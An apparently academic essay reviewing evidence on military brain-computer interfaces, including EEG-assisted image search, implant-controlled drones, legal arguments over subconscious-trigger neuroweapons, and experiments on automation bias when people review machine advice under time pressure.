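The largest reported gains come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone sees a rare object they are looking for, EEG often shows a wave called the P300 about 300 milliseconds later. In 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-range research agency, began a programme to use this signal to help intelligence analysts search satellite images. *Mind Meld for Sat Sort* (2005) reported the programme manager's claim that the brain could signal a discovery three times faster than the analyst could respond. If the signal takes 300 milliseconds, that saves about 600 milliseconds.

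In *Rapid image analysis using neural signals*, Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues (2008) asked seven military analysts to look for surface-to-air missile sites in images each covering over 200 square kilometres. In one condition, the analysts panned and zoomed with ordinary mapping software. In the other, a computer cut the image into small tiles and flashed about ten a second in five-second bursts, while the analysts wore EEG caps and pressed a key whenever they saw a target. Software then combined the brain signals and key presses into a map of likely sites for the analyst to check.

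The analysts covered 0.86 square kilometres a second with the flashed tiles and 0.15 with the mapping software. At those rates, a 200-square-kilometre image takes about four minutes instead of 22. They found 96% of the targets with the tiles and 87% with the software, and averaged 3.9 false alarms with the tiles and 0.8 with the software, though neither difference was statistically significant.

The sixfold gain is based on the speed at which the computer showed the tiles. Each tile covered 0.09 square kilometres, so at ten tiles a second the computer showed 0.9 square kilometres a second. Six analysts worked at that rate and one, who had struggled in training, worked at two-thirds of it, so the average was 0.86. The reported speed seems to leave out the rests between bursts and the time an analyst would need to zoom in and confirm each likely site.

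The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the EEG, because no third group watched the same rapid tiles and only pressed a key. Mathan and colleagues explain why the brain signal should help. People press the key late and after varying delays, so when tiles change every tenth of a second, it is hard to tell which one they were responding to. The brain signal identifies the tile more precisely. Still, most of the speed gain probably comes from showing the tiles faster.

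DARPA's later tests had similar results. Seffers reports in *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence* that 12 Defense Department analysts improved by at least 600% in the programme's second phase, according to its documentation. Todd Hughes, who by then managed the programme, more cautiously expected the method to "at least double" an analyst's search rate. Doubling the rate would still be useful, and may be closer to what an analyst would gain over a full day's work.

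DARPA also built a threat-warning system for soldiers. A wide-angle camera scanned the landscape, software picked out possible threats, and a person wearing an EEG cap viewed about ten of the images a second. According to a DARPA release, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), the software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the person cut this to five, out of 2,304 events an hour, while the system recognised 91% of targets. MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) reports that the participant reviewed recorded footage from military test sites, a calmer task than sentry duty under fire. Devi Parikh, a computer scientist outside the project, warned in the same article that brain signals may vary enough between people to require individual training.

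In this system the person made the software more accurate by rejecting things like swaying branches. That is useful, but it shows how well a person can filter a machine's suggestions, not how much faster the person became.

The method also works only for some targets. In *Through A Scanner Quickly*, Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues showed 12 airport security officers rapid sequences of baggage X-rays. One type of weapon had a standard appearance and the other varied. When the officers saw bags from above, they correctly reported 98% of the standard weapons but only 39% of the variable ones, and they wrongly reported a weapon in 25% of the sequences without one. The variable weapons produced no detectable P300. Missile sites suit the method because their launchers often form a ring joined by paths, so hiding the launchers in barns would presumably defeat it.

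DARPA started this work because people were better than computers at finding things in pictures. Software now does much of the searching, and militaries need people to judge what it finds. A P300 brain signal shows only that something caught the operator's attention, not that the operator has decided to attack it.

### Controlling drones by thought

A BCI that replaces the hand acts on the movement stage. DARPA announced in 2018 that a paralysed man with a brain implant had controlled three simulated aircraft at once and received signals from them, according to Defense One's *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018). The Daily Beast's *The Pentagon's Wild Plan for Mind-Controlled Drones* adds that the man, Nathan Copeland, steered a lead aircraft and kept two others in formation with it, in trials that ended in January 2017. The trials showed that a person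 could control several aircraft this way, but not that it was faster than using a joystick.

*A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides better measurements from more recent medical research. Its participant was a 69-year-old man who cannot use his hands and had 192 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the hand. When he attempted finger movements, software turned his brain signals into movements of a virtual hand. By the end he was hitting 76 finger targets a minute, at about 1.6 seconds for each pair, and could fly a virtual quadcopter through rings. Most pilots already have the skill that the interface gave him.

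The best evidence that an implant can make someone faster than a working hand comes from *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025). The study compared one paralysed man using an implant with 20 people of similar average age using a computer mouse. In the simplest test, participants had to click as soon as a target appeared. The man responded in 137 milliseconds on average, significantly faster than the mouse users as a group, but he was less accurate and clicked more often when he shouldn't have. By the model's standard, some of his speed seems to have come from responding too hastily.

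The second test is more convincing. In a driving simulator, participants braked when an obstacle appeared. The man averaged 290 milliseconds and was again significantly faster than the group, this time with no significant loss of accuracy. He was one person with years of practice on the system, but it makes sense that bypassing the arm and finger saves time.

The implant can't save much time, though. Zou and colleagues counted only responses that came within a second, so mouse users must have averaged less than that, and the implant can have saved at most about 0.7 seconds, less than 3% of a thirty-second check. Better implants won't change this much, because even a perfect one can't save more time than the hand would have taken.

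Communication delays can easily cancel the time that augmentation saves. When a man in California drove a real car in Michigan, at up to four miles an hour, the lag between his commands and their effect on his video averaged 1.33 seconds on one course and 0.75 on another. A shorter link would reduce the lag, but not the part caused by the vehicle and the video.

A military could also improve the controls without intervening in the operator's brain. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steered a simulated swarm by moving their upper bodies. They finished 19.4% faster than with a handheld transmitter, with no detectable difference in accuracy, but the method was more physically demanding. Operators could also use EEG, which doesn't require surgery. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes people flying a real quadcopter this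 way by imagining hand movements, but Zou and colleagues point out that EEG signals are noisy and that using them usually requires a lot of training.

### Sensing overload and shifting the work

A system could give operators less to do when they are struggling, instead of making them faster. Sensors track signs of mental effort, software estimates whether the operator is overloaded, and the system passes some work to a machine or a colleague. The planned takeover function in the Tempest fighter is an extreme version of this.

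Honeywell (2018), which worked on DARPA's analyst programme, has promoted this idea as "dynamic assistance to manage workload". It reported a classification score above 0.80, meaning that when the software compares one overloaded moment with one normal moment, it ranks them correctly more than four times out of five. Guessing would be right half the time.

Software that steps in when it detects that a pilot is overloaded can catch most overloads and still intervene mostly when the pilot is coping. Suppose a pilot is overloaded for 10 minutes out of every 100, and the software catches 80% of the overloaded minutes but also flags 20% of the normal ones. It would flag 8 minutes correctly and 18 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of its interventions would be unnecessary. Designers could require stronger evidence before the software steps in, but it would then miss more overloads.

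Honeywell's score measures how well the software detects a state of mind, not whether operators make better decisions after the system steps in. A colleague who takes over two drones needs time to understand what they have been doing, and the handover may come when nobody has time to explain. Passing the work to a machine is quicker, but then no person makes those decisions. The system could instead use the same sensors to slow the rate at which the drones propose targets, so that augmentation technology creates a pause point.

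### What defence ministries expected

Official forecasts have been much bolder than these results. A 2019 US Army study, *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, judged that two-way BCIs would be feasible by 2050. RAND was more cautious in its 2020 assessment of military BCIs, but it also expected them to speed up communication between people and machines and help one operator control several platforms. The British and German defence ministries published a joint paper on human augmentation in 2021. UK Strategic Command introduced it with *MOD's Universal Soldier*, which described a future in which people could "think and act faster" and easily exploit huge amounts of data.

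Zou and colleagues have shown that augmentation helped one man act faster, by less than a second. Thinking faster is a different achievement, which would require soldiers or airmen to reach sound decisions sooner. The evidence for that so far consists of modest and inconsistent gains from tDCS, mostly on laboratory tasks. A two-way link might eventually help by delivering information faster than a screen can, but the pilot would still have to weigh it.

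RAND's expectation that an operator could control several platforms has more support, since Copeland did it in simulation. But steering is a small part of the problem for Enemark's pilot, who runs out of time deciding what the drones should attack.

The weapons are also arriving sooner than the forecast augmentation. The US Air Force ordered its first drone wingmen in 2026, while the Army forecasts the neural link for 2050. The strongest BCI results of 2025 came from medical research with paralysed volunteers who already had implants, whereas an air force would have to justify brain surgery on healthy pilots.

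## Does a neurally augmented operator still deliberate?

An implant that saves less than a second gives a pilot almost no extra time to think. But it can affect whether the pilot thinks at all, because it changes the steps between seeing a target and attacking it. Some writers expect neural links to let people keep making decisions in wars that would otherwise be too fast for them. Others expect that people will stay connected but no longer make the decisions.

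### The case for neural links

RAND suggested in its 2020 report that BCIs might be "the only way to have humans remain effectively engaged in decisionmaking" in war. Enemark presents this as a prediction, but RAND made it conditional on machines pushing combat beyond the speed of human thought, a hypothesis it did not try to prove. That hypothesis is true of very fast missiles but false of lists of fixed targets. More important here, RAND left open whether people with BCIs could make "meaningful decisions" at such a pace.

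The report's own evidence comes from a one-day game in July 2018. Military officers and technical experts worked through two urban missions, clearing a building and responding to an ambush, and chose from six imagined BCI tools. They were keenest on tools for deciding jointly with machines, controlling systems directly and improving physical performance. The game is useful evidence of what officers might want, but it can't show how well they would decide with a BCI because nobody used one.

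Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle (2021), in *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command*, are more hopeful. In a passage that Enemark quotes, they argue that neural networks of people and machines could close the responsibility gap by keeping the operator in the loop, "applying legal and ethical judgment". They don't expect the technology to do this alone, and also call for a collaborative form of command and a framework of "cyborg ethics" to secure human control. This makes their claim easier to accept but weaker as an argument for BCIs, since better command arrangements would help operators with ordinary screens too.

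The most concrete benefit is a quicker override. Enemark himself accepts that a pilot with a BCI could stop a drone sooner after noticing that its software had mistaken a civilian aircraft for a threat. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers 450 metres in half a second, so a quicker override could occasionally save an airliner. But the pilot has to notice the mistake first, and a faster connection to the drone doesn't help with that.

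Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, wrote in a 2025 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that sensors for detecting overload could also record a soldier's mental state, which might help investigators judge whether an attack was deliberate. A record of low stress wouldn't prove that the soldier had weighed the decision, though, because someone who approves every recommendation without looking may also be relaxed.

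### Speed or judgment

In *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, Noll (2014), a professor of international law at Lund University, argues that some neural weapons cannot be both fast and lawful. He compares three cases. In the first, a soldier with a computer-aided weapon sees someone and consciously works out whether that person is an enemy, an ally or a civilian. In the second, a jet's sensors detect the ultraviolet light from an approaching missile and a computer launches decoys, without anyone interpreting the light. In the third, a drone operator wears an EEG cap, and a computer opens fire when it detects that the operator's brain has reacted to a target.

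The third case matters because the brain reacts to a target before the person is aware of having seen it. Noll puts the time to detect and classify a target at 200 milliseconds. A weapon that fired on this reaction would skip the conscious decision as well as the hand movement. Noll uses the word "neuroweapon" only for weapons that use brain signals in this way to eliminate conscious thought before an attack.

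His argument against them goes roughly like this:

1. A neuroweapon is faster than other weapons because it acts on brain signals that come before conscious thought.
2. The law of war forbids attacks that the attacker can expect to cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage.
3. To apply that rule, someone has to imagine harm that hasn't happened yet and reason about whether the advantage justifies it.
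4. People can't do this subconsciously in a fraction of a second, so the operator can't apply the rule.
5. A superior could consciously review each target before the weapon fires, but the review would use up the time that the weapon saved.

The military can therefore have the speed or the judgment, but not both.

The last step is hard to dispute, because if the weapon saves half a second, a five-second review takes ten times that long. Noll also doubts that the superior would review the targets properly. The weapon would seem to have the authority of neuroscience behind it, and the superior would know that every second of thought slowed it down, so they might well simply approve the targets.

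The fourth step is weaker. Noll says it is hard to see how imagination and reasoning could take place subconsciously and at the necessary speed. That may well be right, but it isn't evidence that they can't. He also draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that applying the law depends on language, as when a commander talks a strike over with a legal adviser. Readers who don't share this view of language can still accept the dilemma, but they will need another reason to believe the fourth step.

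In some attacks, a commander could also avoid the dilemma by deciding beforehand that an area contains no civilians and that any tank in it is a lawful target. The weighing would then be over before the operator put on the cap, and the operator's brain would only have to spot tanks. This is advance authorisation, and its usual weakness is that nobody weighs later facts, such as a family sheltering behind one of the tanks.

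The dilemma may also concern a weapon that militaries no longer have much reason to build. Noll assumed in 2014 that the brain could classify a target much faster than a computer. Software can now classify an image in well under 200 milliseconds. A force willing to skip conscious thought could use an autonomous weapon instead, and would gain little by keeping a human brain in the circuit.

### Conscious and subconscious triggers

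The dilemma applies only to BCIs that attack before the operator is aware of the target, not to those that just deliver information or transmit a choice the operator has already made. The same brain signal can raise the dilemma or not, depending on what it triggers. The brain signals of DARPA's image analysts marked likely missile sites on a map, and the analysts then checked those sites. If the signals had launched missiles instead, the system would have been a neuroweapon.

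Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, makes a similar legal distinction. She imagines a soldier with a brain implant who controls an armed ground vehicle. In one version, the soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, chooses a target, and fires by imagining pressing a button with the right hand. Koecke considers this lawful because the soldier can hesitate and look again, as with any remote-controlled gun. In the other version, the soldier watches a rapid series of images, each shown for 200 to 500 milliseconds, and the gun fires whenever software detects the brain's response to a target. She thinks the law prohibits this weapon however carefully a military uses it.

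Her reasons differ from Noll's. She points out that soldiers in the heat of combat don't hold an inner debate either, and that the ICRC's commentary treats proportionality as largely a matter of "common sense and good faith". She allows that a soldier might judge proportionality subconsciously. She objects that the soldier can't guide, predict or veto the result. The soldier can switch the system off at any time, but can't stop a particular shot, because the command to fire goes out before the soldier knows about it.

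A military might try to answer this by showing soldiers simulated targets, recording their brain responses, and later asking the same soldiers to judge the targets without time pressure. If the responses nearly always matched the later judgments, perhaps nobody would need a veto. Koecke replies that the law requires constant care to spare civilians, and that letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious precaution that is available. In her view, the subconscious decision can at best be as good as the conscious one.

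The little evidence she cites suggests that it would do worse. In a 2017 US Army study, participants had to respond to images of people with guns and not to images of people without them. Median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. Suppose a gun with a subconscious trigger is used on a street with 100 unarmed people and five armed ones, and the error rate is 5% for each group. It would fire at five unarmed people and about five armed ones. At 12%, it would fire at twelve unarmed people and four or five armed ones.

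Not everyone with a gun is a lawful target. Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon because a wolf has taken one of his goats. A soldier who can wait might see the wolf, but the brain's first response would probably be the same whether the man was firing at the wolf or at the platoon.

Koecke gives two answers to the objection that waiting is dangerous when the enemy does not wait. First, if the law prohibits subconscious triggers, it prohibits them for both sides, so neither falls behind. Second, a force that speeds up combat by choosing faster weapons can't then use the speed of combat to justify them. The first answer assumes that the enemy obeys the law, which a commander may be unwilling to rely on. The second is better, though it doesn't help a force whose enemy chose the pace. Koecke also acknowledges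 that some lawyers would weigh these matters attack by attack rather than ban the weapon in advance.

The conscious trigger depends on software to decode what the soldier wants, and the software can get this wrong. Gielas warns that after an accidental killing it may be hard to tell whether the soldier intended it, the device malfunctioned or the software misread the signal. RAND reported that decoding software needs regular recalibration and can fail when the person, the task or the time frame changes. Errors are a particular problem for deliberation, because a soldier who is considering an attack may imagine carrying it out, and the software must not mistake this for the decision to attack. Designers could require a second, confirming signal or an ordinary switch, though this would lose a little of the time saved.

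### Can experts judge well at a glance?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that good judgment takes time. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein gives the best reason to doubt this. In the 1980s he and his colleagues began studying how fire commanders make decisions under pressure, and found that the commanders rarely compared options. They usually recognised a fire as a familiar kind and thought of a response that had worked before. They then imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem.

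Klein later described a case from the 1991 Gulf War. An officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester had to decide whether a radar contact was an Iraqi missile or an American aircraft returning from a mission. He felt sure it was a missile, ordered the ship to shoot it down, and was right, but he couldn't explain how he had known. Klein's explanation was that the missile flew lower than the aircraft, so the radar first picked it up further from the coast. The officer had noticed the difference without realising it.

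If experts can judge this well at a glance, an experienced pilot may check as well in twelve seconds as in thirty. Not every quick approval is ratification, since the Gloucester's officer would presumably have reacted differently to an ordinary aircraft.

But Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist better known for studying how intuition goes wrong, agreed in a 2009 paper that intuition is reliable only under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough that the available cues reliably indicate what is going on, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that feeling confident is not good evidence of being right, because people often feel confident when neither condition holds.

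The Gloucester's officer came fairly close to meeting these conditions. He may never have seen that kind of missile attack, but American aircraft had been returning along the same route, so he had learned what normal traffic looked like.

Pilots who choose targets on the ground are often in a worse position. They may never find out who died in a strike they approved, or whether a target they refused to strike was military. An enemy who hides among civilians also makes the cues less reliable. Training can provide the missing feedback, but only for the kinds of mistake the trainers thought to include.

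Intuition is also better at some parts of the decision than others. An expert may recognize a missile launcher at once. But whether destroying it would cause excessive harm depends partly on facts that an image of it doesn't show, such as who is in the building next door and how much the launcher matters to the battle. Those facts can change while the launcher looks the same.

Klein's research therefore counts against Noll's more demanding view of judgment, on which the law depends on discussion and explicit reasoning. But it doesn't show that an operator firing a neuroweapon exercises judgment. Klein's commanders imagined carrying out their plan before acting on it, which might take only a few seconds but gave them a chance to notice that it would fail. A gun that fires on the brain's first response uses the operator's quick recognition but fires before the operator can make that check.

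People rely on gut feelings in life-and-death decisions, but Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, thinks it risky to rely on them alone and suggests that a BCI might supply data to check them against. Users would also need to be able to override the machine unconditionally.

A gut feeling may be more useful for stopping an attack than for starting one. When someone watches a machine make a mistake, their brain often produces a measurable response almost immediately. Gielas describes early experiments that use this signal to correct the behaviour of robots and AI systems. A weapon could hold fire when it detects the signal, until the operator has consciously decided what to do. False alarms would delay firing, which could be fatal in missile defence. Against most ground targets, a delay of a few seconds would do much less harm than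 a mistaken shot.

### When the machine's output feels like the pilot's own thought

A two-way BCI avoids Noll's dilemma, since the pilot remains conscious and nothing fires without a decision. Enemark thinks it threatens deliberation in a different way. Today a pilot reads the software's output on a screen and can see that it comes from the software. A two-way link would send that output straight into the brain. The pilot might then feel "at one" with the machine, and the idea of overriding it could "cease to make any sense", even though the pilot would still have the power to do so.

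If pilots couldn't tell the software's conclusions from their own perceptions, the problem would be worse than ordinary automation bias. They wouldn't know what to be suspicious of, whereas a pilot who trusts a screen too much can at least learn to be suspicious of the screen.

Enemark is right to hedge this argument, because he offers no experiment in which it happened. The nearest evidence comes from research on artificial limbs. RAND describes DARPA-backed work in which brain stimulation produced sensations that users perceived as coming from their own hand. So people can experience an artificial signal as part of themselves. But a feeling of touch is very different from a belief that an aircraft is hostile, and RAND reported in 2020 that sending detailed information directly into the brain was not yet feasible.

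*Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, does not assess the risks in depth, partly because military neurotechnology is still at an early stage.

The argument also overlooks how often people doubt their own thoughts. A driver who feels at one with a car can still notice it skidding, and a witness may decide that what looked like a gun was probably a phone. So a pilot might question the software's conclusion even if it felt like their own. Enemark could reply that people correct a first impression by looking again, and that the pilot's second look would come through the same link. That seems right, so the pilot needs at least one source of information that doesn't pass through the software, and some way to tell it apart from what the software provides. Designers could, for example, deliver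 the software's conclusions only as a distinctive sensation in one hand.

This objection applies to caps as well as implants. Enemark also objects to implants in particular, because an enemy might kill captured pilots for fear that they could still summon their drones. That is a good reason to hesitate before implanting anyone, however well they deliberate.

### Who directs whom?

Enemark supports his warning with an image from *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023). Scharre had used the centaur, with its human head and horse's body, as a model for teams in which people direct machines, and RAND thought BCIs could make such teams work. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to resemble the minotaur instead, with its bull's head and man's body. In these teams, an AI would choose targets and set goals, while people carried, loaded and repaired the weapons.

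Their main reason is that AI has advanced faster at planning and identifying targets than robots have at crossing mud or clearing buildings. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to collect and where to find it, and to trucking companies whose software assigns drivers their routes. They expect something similar in combat. A soldier's headset might display advice based on many more sensors than the soldier has. Once that advice is usually right, anyone who ignores it puts the rest of the unit at risk, so soldiers gradually come to treat it as an order.

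The warehouses exist, but extrapolating from them to combat is conjecture. The law expects soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, whereas nobody asks warehouse workers to judge whether fetching a parcel is right. Sparrow and Henschke also don't discuss brain interfaces. Their evidence about trust comes from research on automation bias, and Enemark extends the idea to a pilot with a BCI.

Still, he treats deference to the machine as a failure, while they argue that it may be reasonable, and even a duty, when the machine has the better view. A pilot who overrules more accurate software on a hunch could kill more civilians than one who obeys it. This is a serious problem for anyone who values deliberation for its results. The pilot could perhaps defer on what an object is and still decide whether to attack it, but only if the software leaves that decision open.

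Sparrow and Henschke accept that people may remain in charge at a higher level. An AI might direct a squad while a human officer directs the AI. The officer could then deliberate about the mission, though not about each target.

A BCI lets the pilot act sooner, whether the pilot is choosing the targets or only passing on the software's choices, so the faster link does not determine who is in charge.

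### Three devices

Suppose that a drone's software has tagged an airliner as hostile. The test for deliberation gives different results for three devices:

| Condition | Conscious trigger | Subconscious trigger | Two-way link that delivers the software's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Depends on the cockpit displays | Only a brief look at an image | None from the link itself |
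| Time for an alternative | About the same as with a button | None | Slightly more, if the pilot uses it |
| Power to stop | Yes | Only by switching off the system beforehand | Yes, unless refusing becomes unthinkable |
| Different facts, different decision | As likely as with a button | Only if the facts change the brain's first response | Unknown |

The conscious trigger is the easiest to assess because it leaves the pilot's deliberation unchanged. A pilot who checks the aircraft's transponder, considers that it might be an airliner and then decides has deliberated just as much whether the command goes through a thumb or an electrode. A pilot who would have pressed a button without looking will do the same with a BCI.

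The subconscious trigger fails because the pilot has no time to consider an alternative and can't stop the shot. It does respond to the facts, though like a smoke alarm it doesn't weigh them. In the Army study, participants' responses distinguished armed from unarmed people most of the time. A weapon built on such responses would attack more often when the target was lawful than when it wasn't, so it could do well on the comparison of conditional rates that exposes ratification.

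The two-way link is the uncertain case, and an experiment could settle much of it. Researchers could plant wrong recommendations in a simulator, showing them to some pilots on a screen and sending them to others through the link. They could then count how often each group approved them. If pilots with the link approved more of the errors and judged correct recommendations no better, that would be some evidence for Enemark's fear. The result would probably depend on what the link carried. The word "hostile" would only repeat the software's mistake, but the airliner's transponder signal would give the pilot a reason to question it.

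## What do experiments show about people reviewing machine advice in a hurry?

Researchers can test whether people notice a machine's mistakes by planting them on an ordinary screen, without a brain link. Several experiments add a time limit. Few of the participants have been soldiers, but the results still bear directly on whether a hurried reviewer deliberates or just approves the machine's advice.

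### The errors of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when software labels a school bus as a military truck and the reviewer approves the strike. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a reviewer might not notice a school beside a real military truck because the software failed to mark the school. Omissions may be harder to catch, since nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

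Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer rejects advice that is correct or that comes from a machine more reliable than the reviewer. This can also kill people, for instance if a crew dismisses a correct "civilian" label.

More accurate machines can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake when the machine is accurate, so people check less carefully.

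More accurate software can lead to fewer mistaken attacks even if its reviewers become complacent. Suppose one program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its reviewer catches half of them, so 50 get through. A better program makes 20 mistakes and its complacent reviewer catches two, so 18 get through. The danger is that the better program may get worse without anyone noticing. If an enemy learned to fool it and its mistakes rose to 100, a reviewer who still caught one in ten would let 90 through.

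### Cadets and civilians

The most direct evidence about future officers comes from an aircraft-recognition test. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, first gave it to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents saw a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After most of these ten rounds, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep their answer or switch. Some advisers had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training", while others were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

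People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. They may be right, but their measure includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more bias.

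The follow-up study measures mistakes directly. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

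| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Adjusted probability of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and fourth rows cover different sets of trials. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the analysed trials, including those with right advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The 8.3% and 18.2% cover only trials with wrong advice, and Kahn and colleagues adjusted them for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. They are about twice as high mainly because about half of the advice was wrong. On either measure, the cadets made errors of commission less than half as often as the civilians.

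Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, and found no significant difference between the groups. If only about half of the trials had right advice, the 45% of all trials in this row amounts to about nine in ten of those with right advice. Cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so many of them presumably already had the right answer and kept it, rather than rejecting the advice. The number of trials fits this reading, because it roughly matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the first answer. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, so it is poor evidence of how common algorithm aversion is.

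The civilians' errors may also be more reasonable than they look. During practice they got 52% right, about the same as chance, and it makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the other differences, which is some evidence against this explanation.

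Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets did know more about AI, and they doubted that it was more accurate than people, whereas the civilians tended to believe it was. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for advisers with extensive testing as for those still in testing, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both. But AI background did not predict errors in the adjusted analysis either. Other differences between the groups could also explain part of the gap. West Point selects its students, and a cadet doing a test for a course may try harder than someone filling in an online survey. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

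The result has other limitations. Most of the cadets had never had to identify a real target. The task was simple and had a definite right answer, unlike a judgment about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The test could not measure omissions, because respondents never had a chance to correct something the adviser had failed to mention.

The experiment also did not isolate time pressure. Every test round had a time limit, and the harder rounds combined shorter limits with more heavily obscured aircraft. In the nine-country study, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but this could be due to the shorter limits, the harder-to-see aircraft or both.

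### Does time pressure make people rely on machines more?

To answer this, researchers need to give people the same task with more time and with less. The results conflict.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people doing a simulated search for targets from a drone depended more on an automated aid when they were short of time. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), found that relying on a good aid in this way helped less when the targets were easy to find. In the earlier research, people with plenty of time had tended to ignore a good aid and do worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure can therefore reduce people's aversion to algorithms without improving their judgment.

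A larger experiment also found that time pressure raised reliance on the AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some of the 316 participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, and others saw no clock.

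When the recommendation appeared alongside the question, people followed second-best or wrong advice 41% of the time without a clock and 59% of the time with one. When people had to answer before they saw the recommendation, the increase was smaller, from 36% to 44%.

When hurried, people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start took 41 seconds over each alien instead of 76, and their average score fell only from 77% to 74%. Without AI, time pressure lowered the average score from 66% to 51%. The hurried people with AI accepted many more of its mistakes, but a commander who looked only at speed and overall accuracy might think they were doing fine.

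Swaroop and colleagues had earlier run the experiment with 159 people who worked both with and without time pressure. Reliance on bad advice rose only from 51% to 56% under time pressure, an increase that was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people who had been rushed kept hurrying after the time pressure ended. If soldiers do the same, they may not return to careful checking on a quiet day after weeks of rushed reviews.

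Other experiments found that time pressure did not increase reliance on the machine, or reduced it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite 2022 work by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people may rely less on a machine when time is short. Rieger and Manzey's participants inspected X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the advice came before they looked, time pressure worsened their performance whether or not they had an aid. When it came afterwards, time pressure hurt only the people working without one. Hurrying people did not make them more accurate overall in either case, whereas it had with Rice's reliable aid.

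Another luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had a similar result. Accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high, mainly because hurried people missed more targets. They were also slightly less accurate with the aid than without it.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person, displaying each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer from facial recognition software that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. But Hua and colleagues point out that first answers were less accurate after shorter looks, so accurate software contradicted more of them.

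When the software was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44% between their first and second answers after a two-second look, and by 31% after a ten-second look. This is what we would expect if time pressure increased automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. The software made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

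A less prominent but more worrying result from the same experiment is that people switched to the software's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Those who had been guessing switched in 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. The figures were 16% and 15% for those who had answered "probably", and 7% in both cases for those who had answered "definitely". The comparison is rough, because the totals include trials in which the person already agreed with the software. Still, people seem to have decided whether to switch largely by how sure they were of themselves, and not by anything about the particular advice. The photographs had vanished before the software's answer appeared, so people had no independent information left to check it against.

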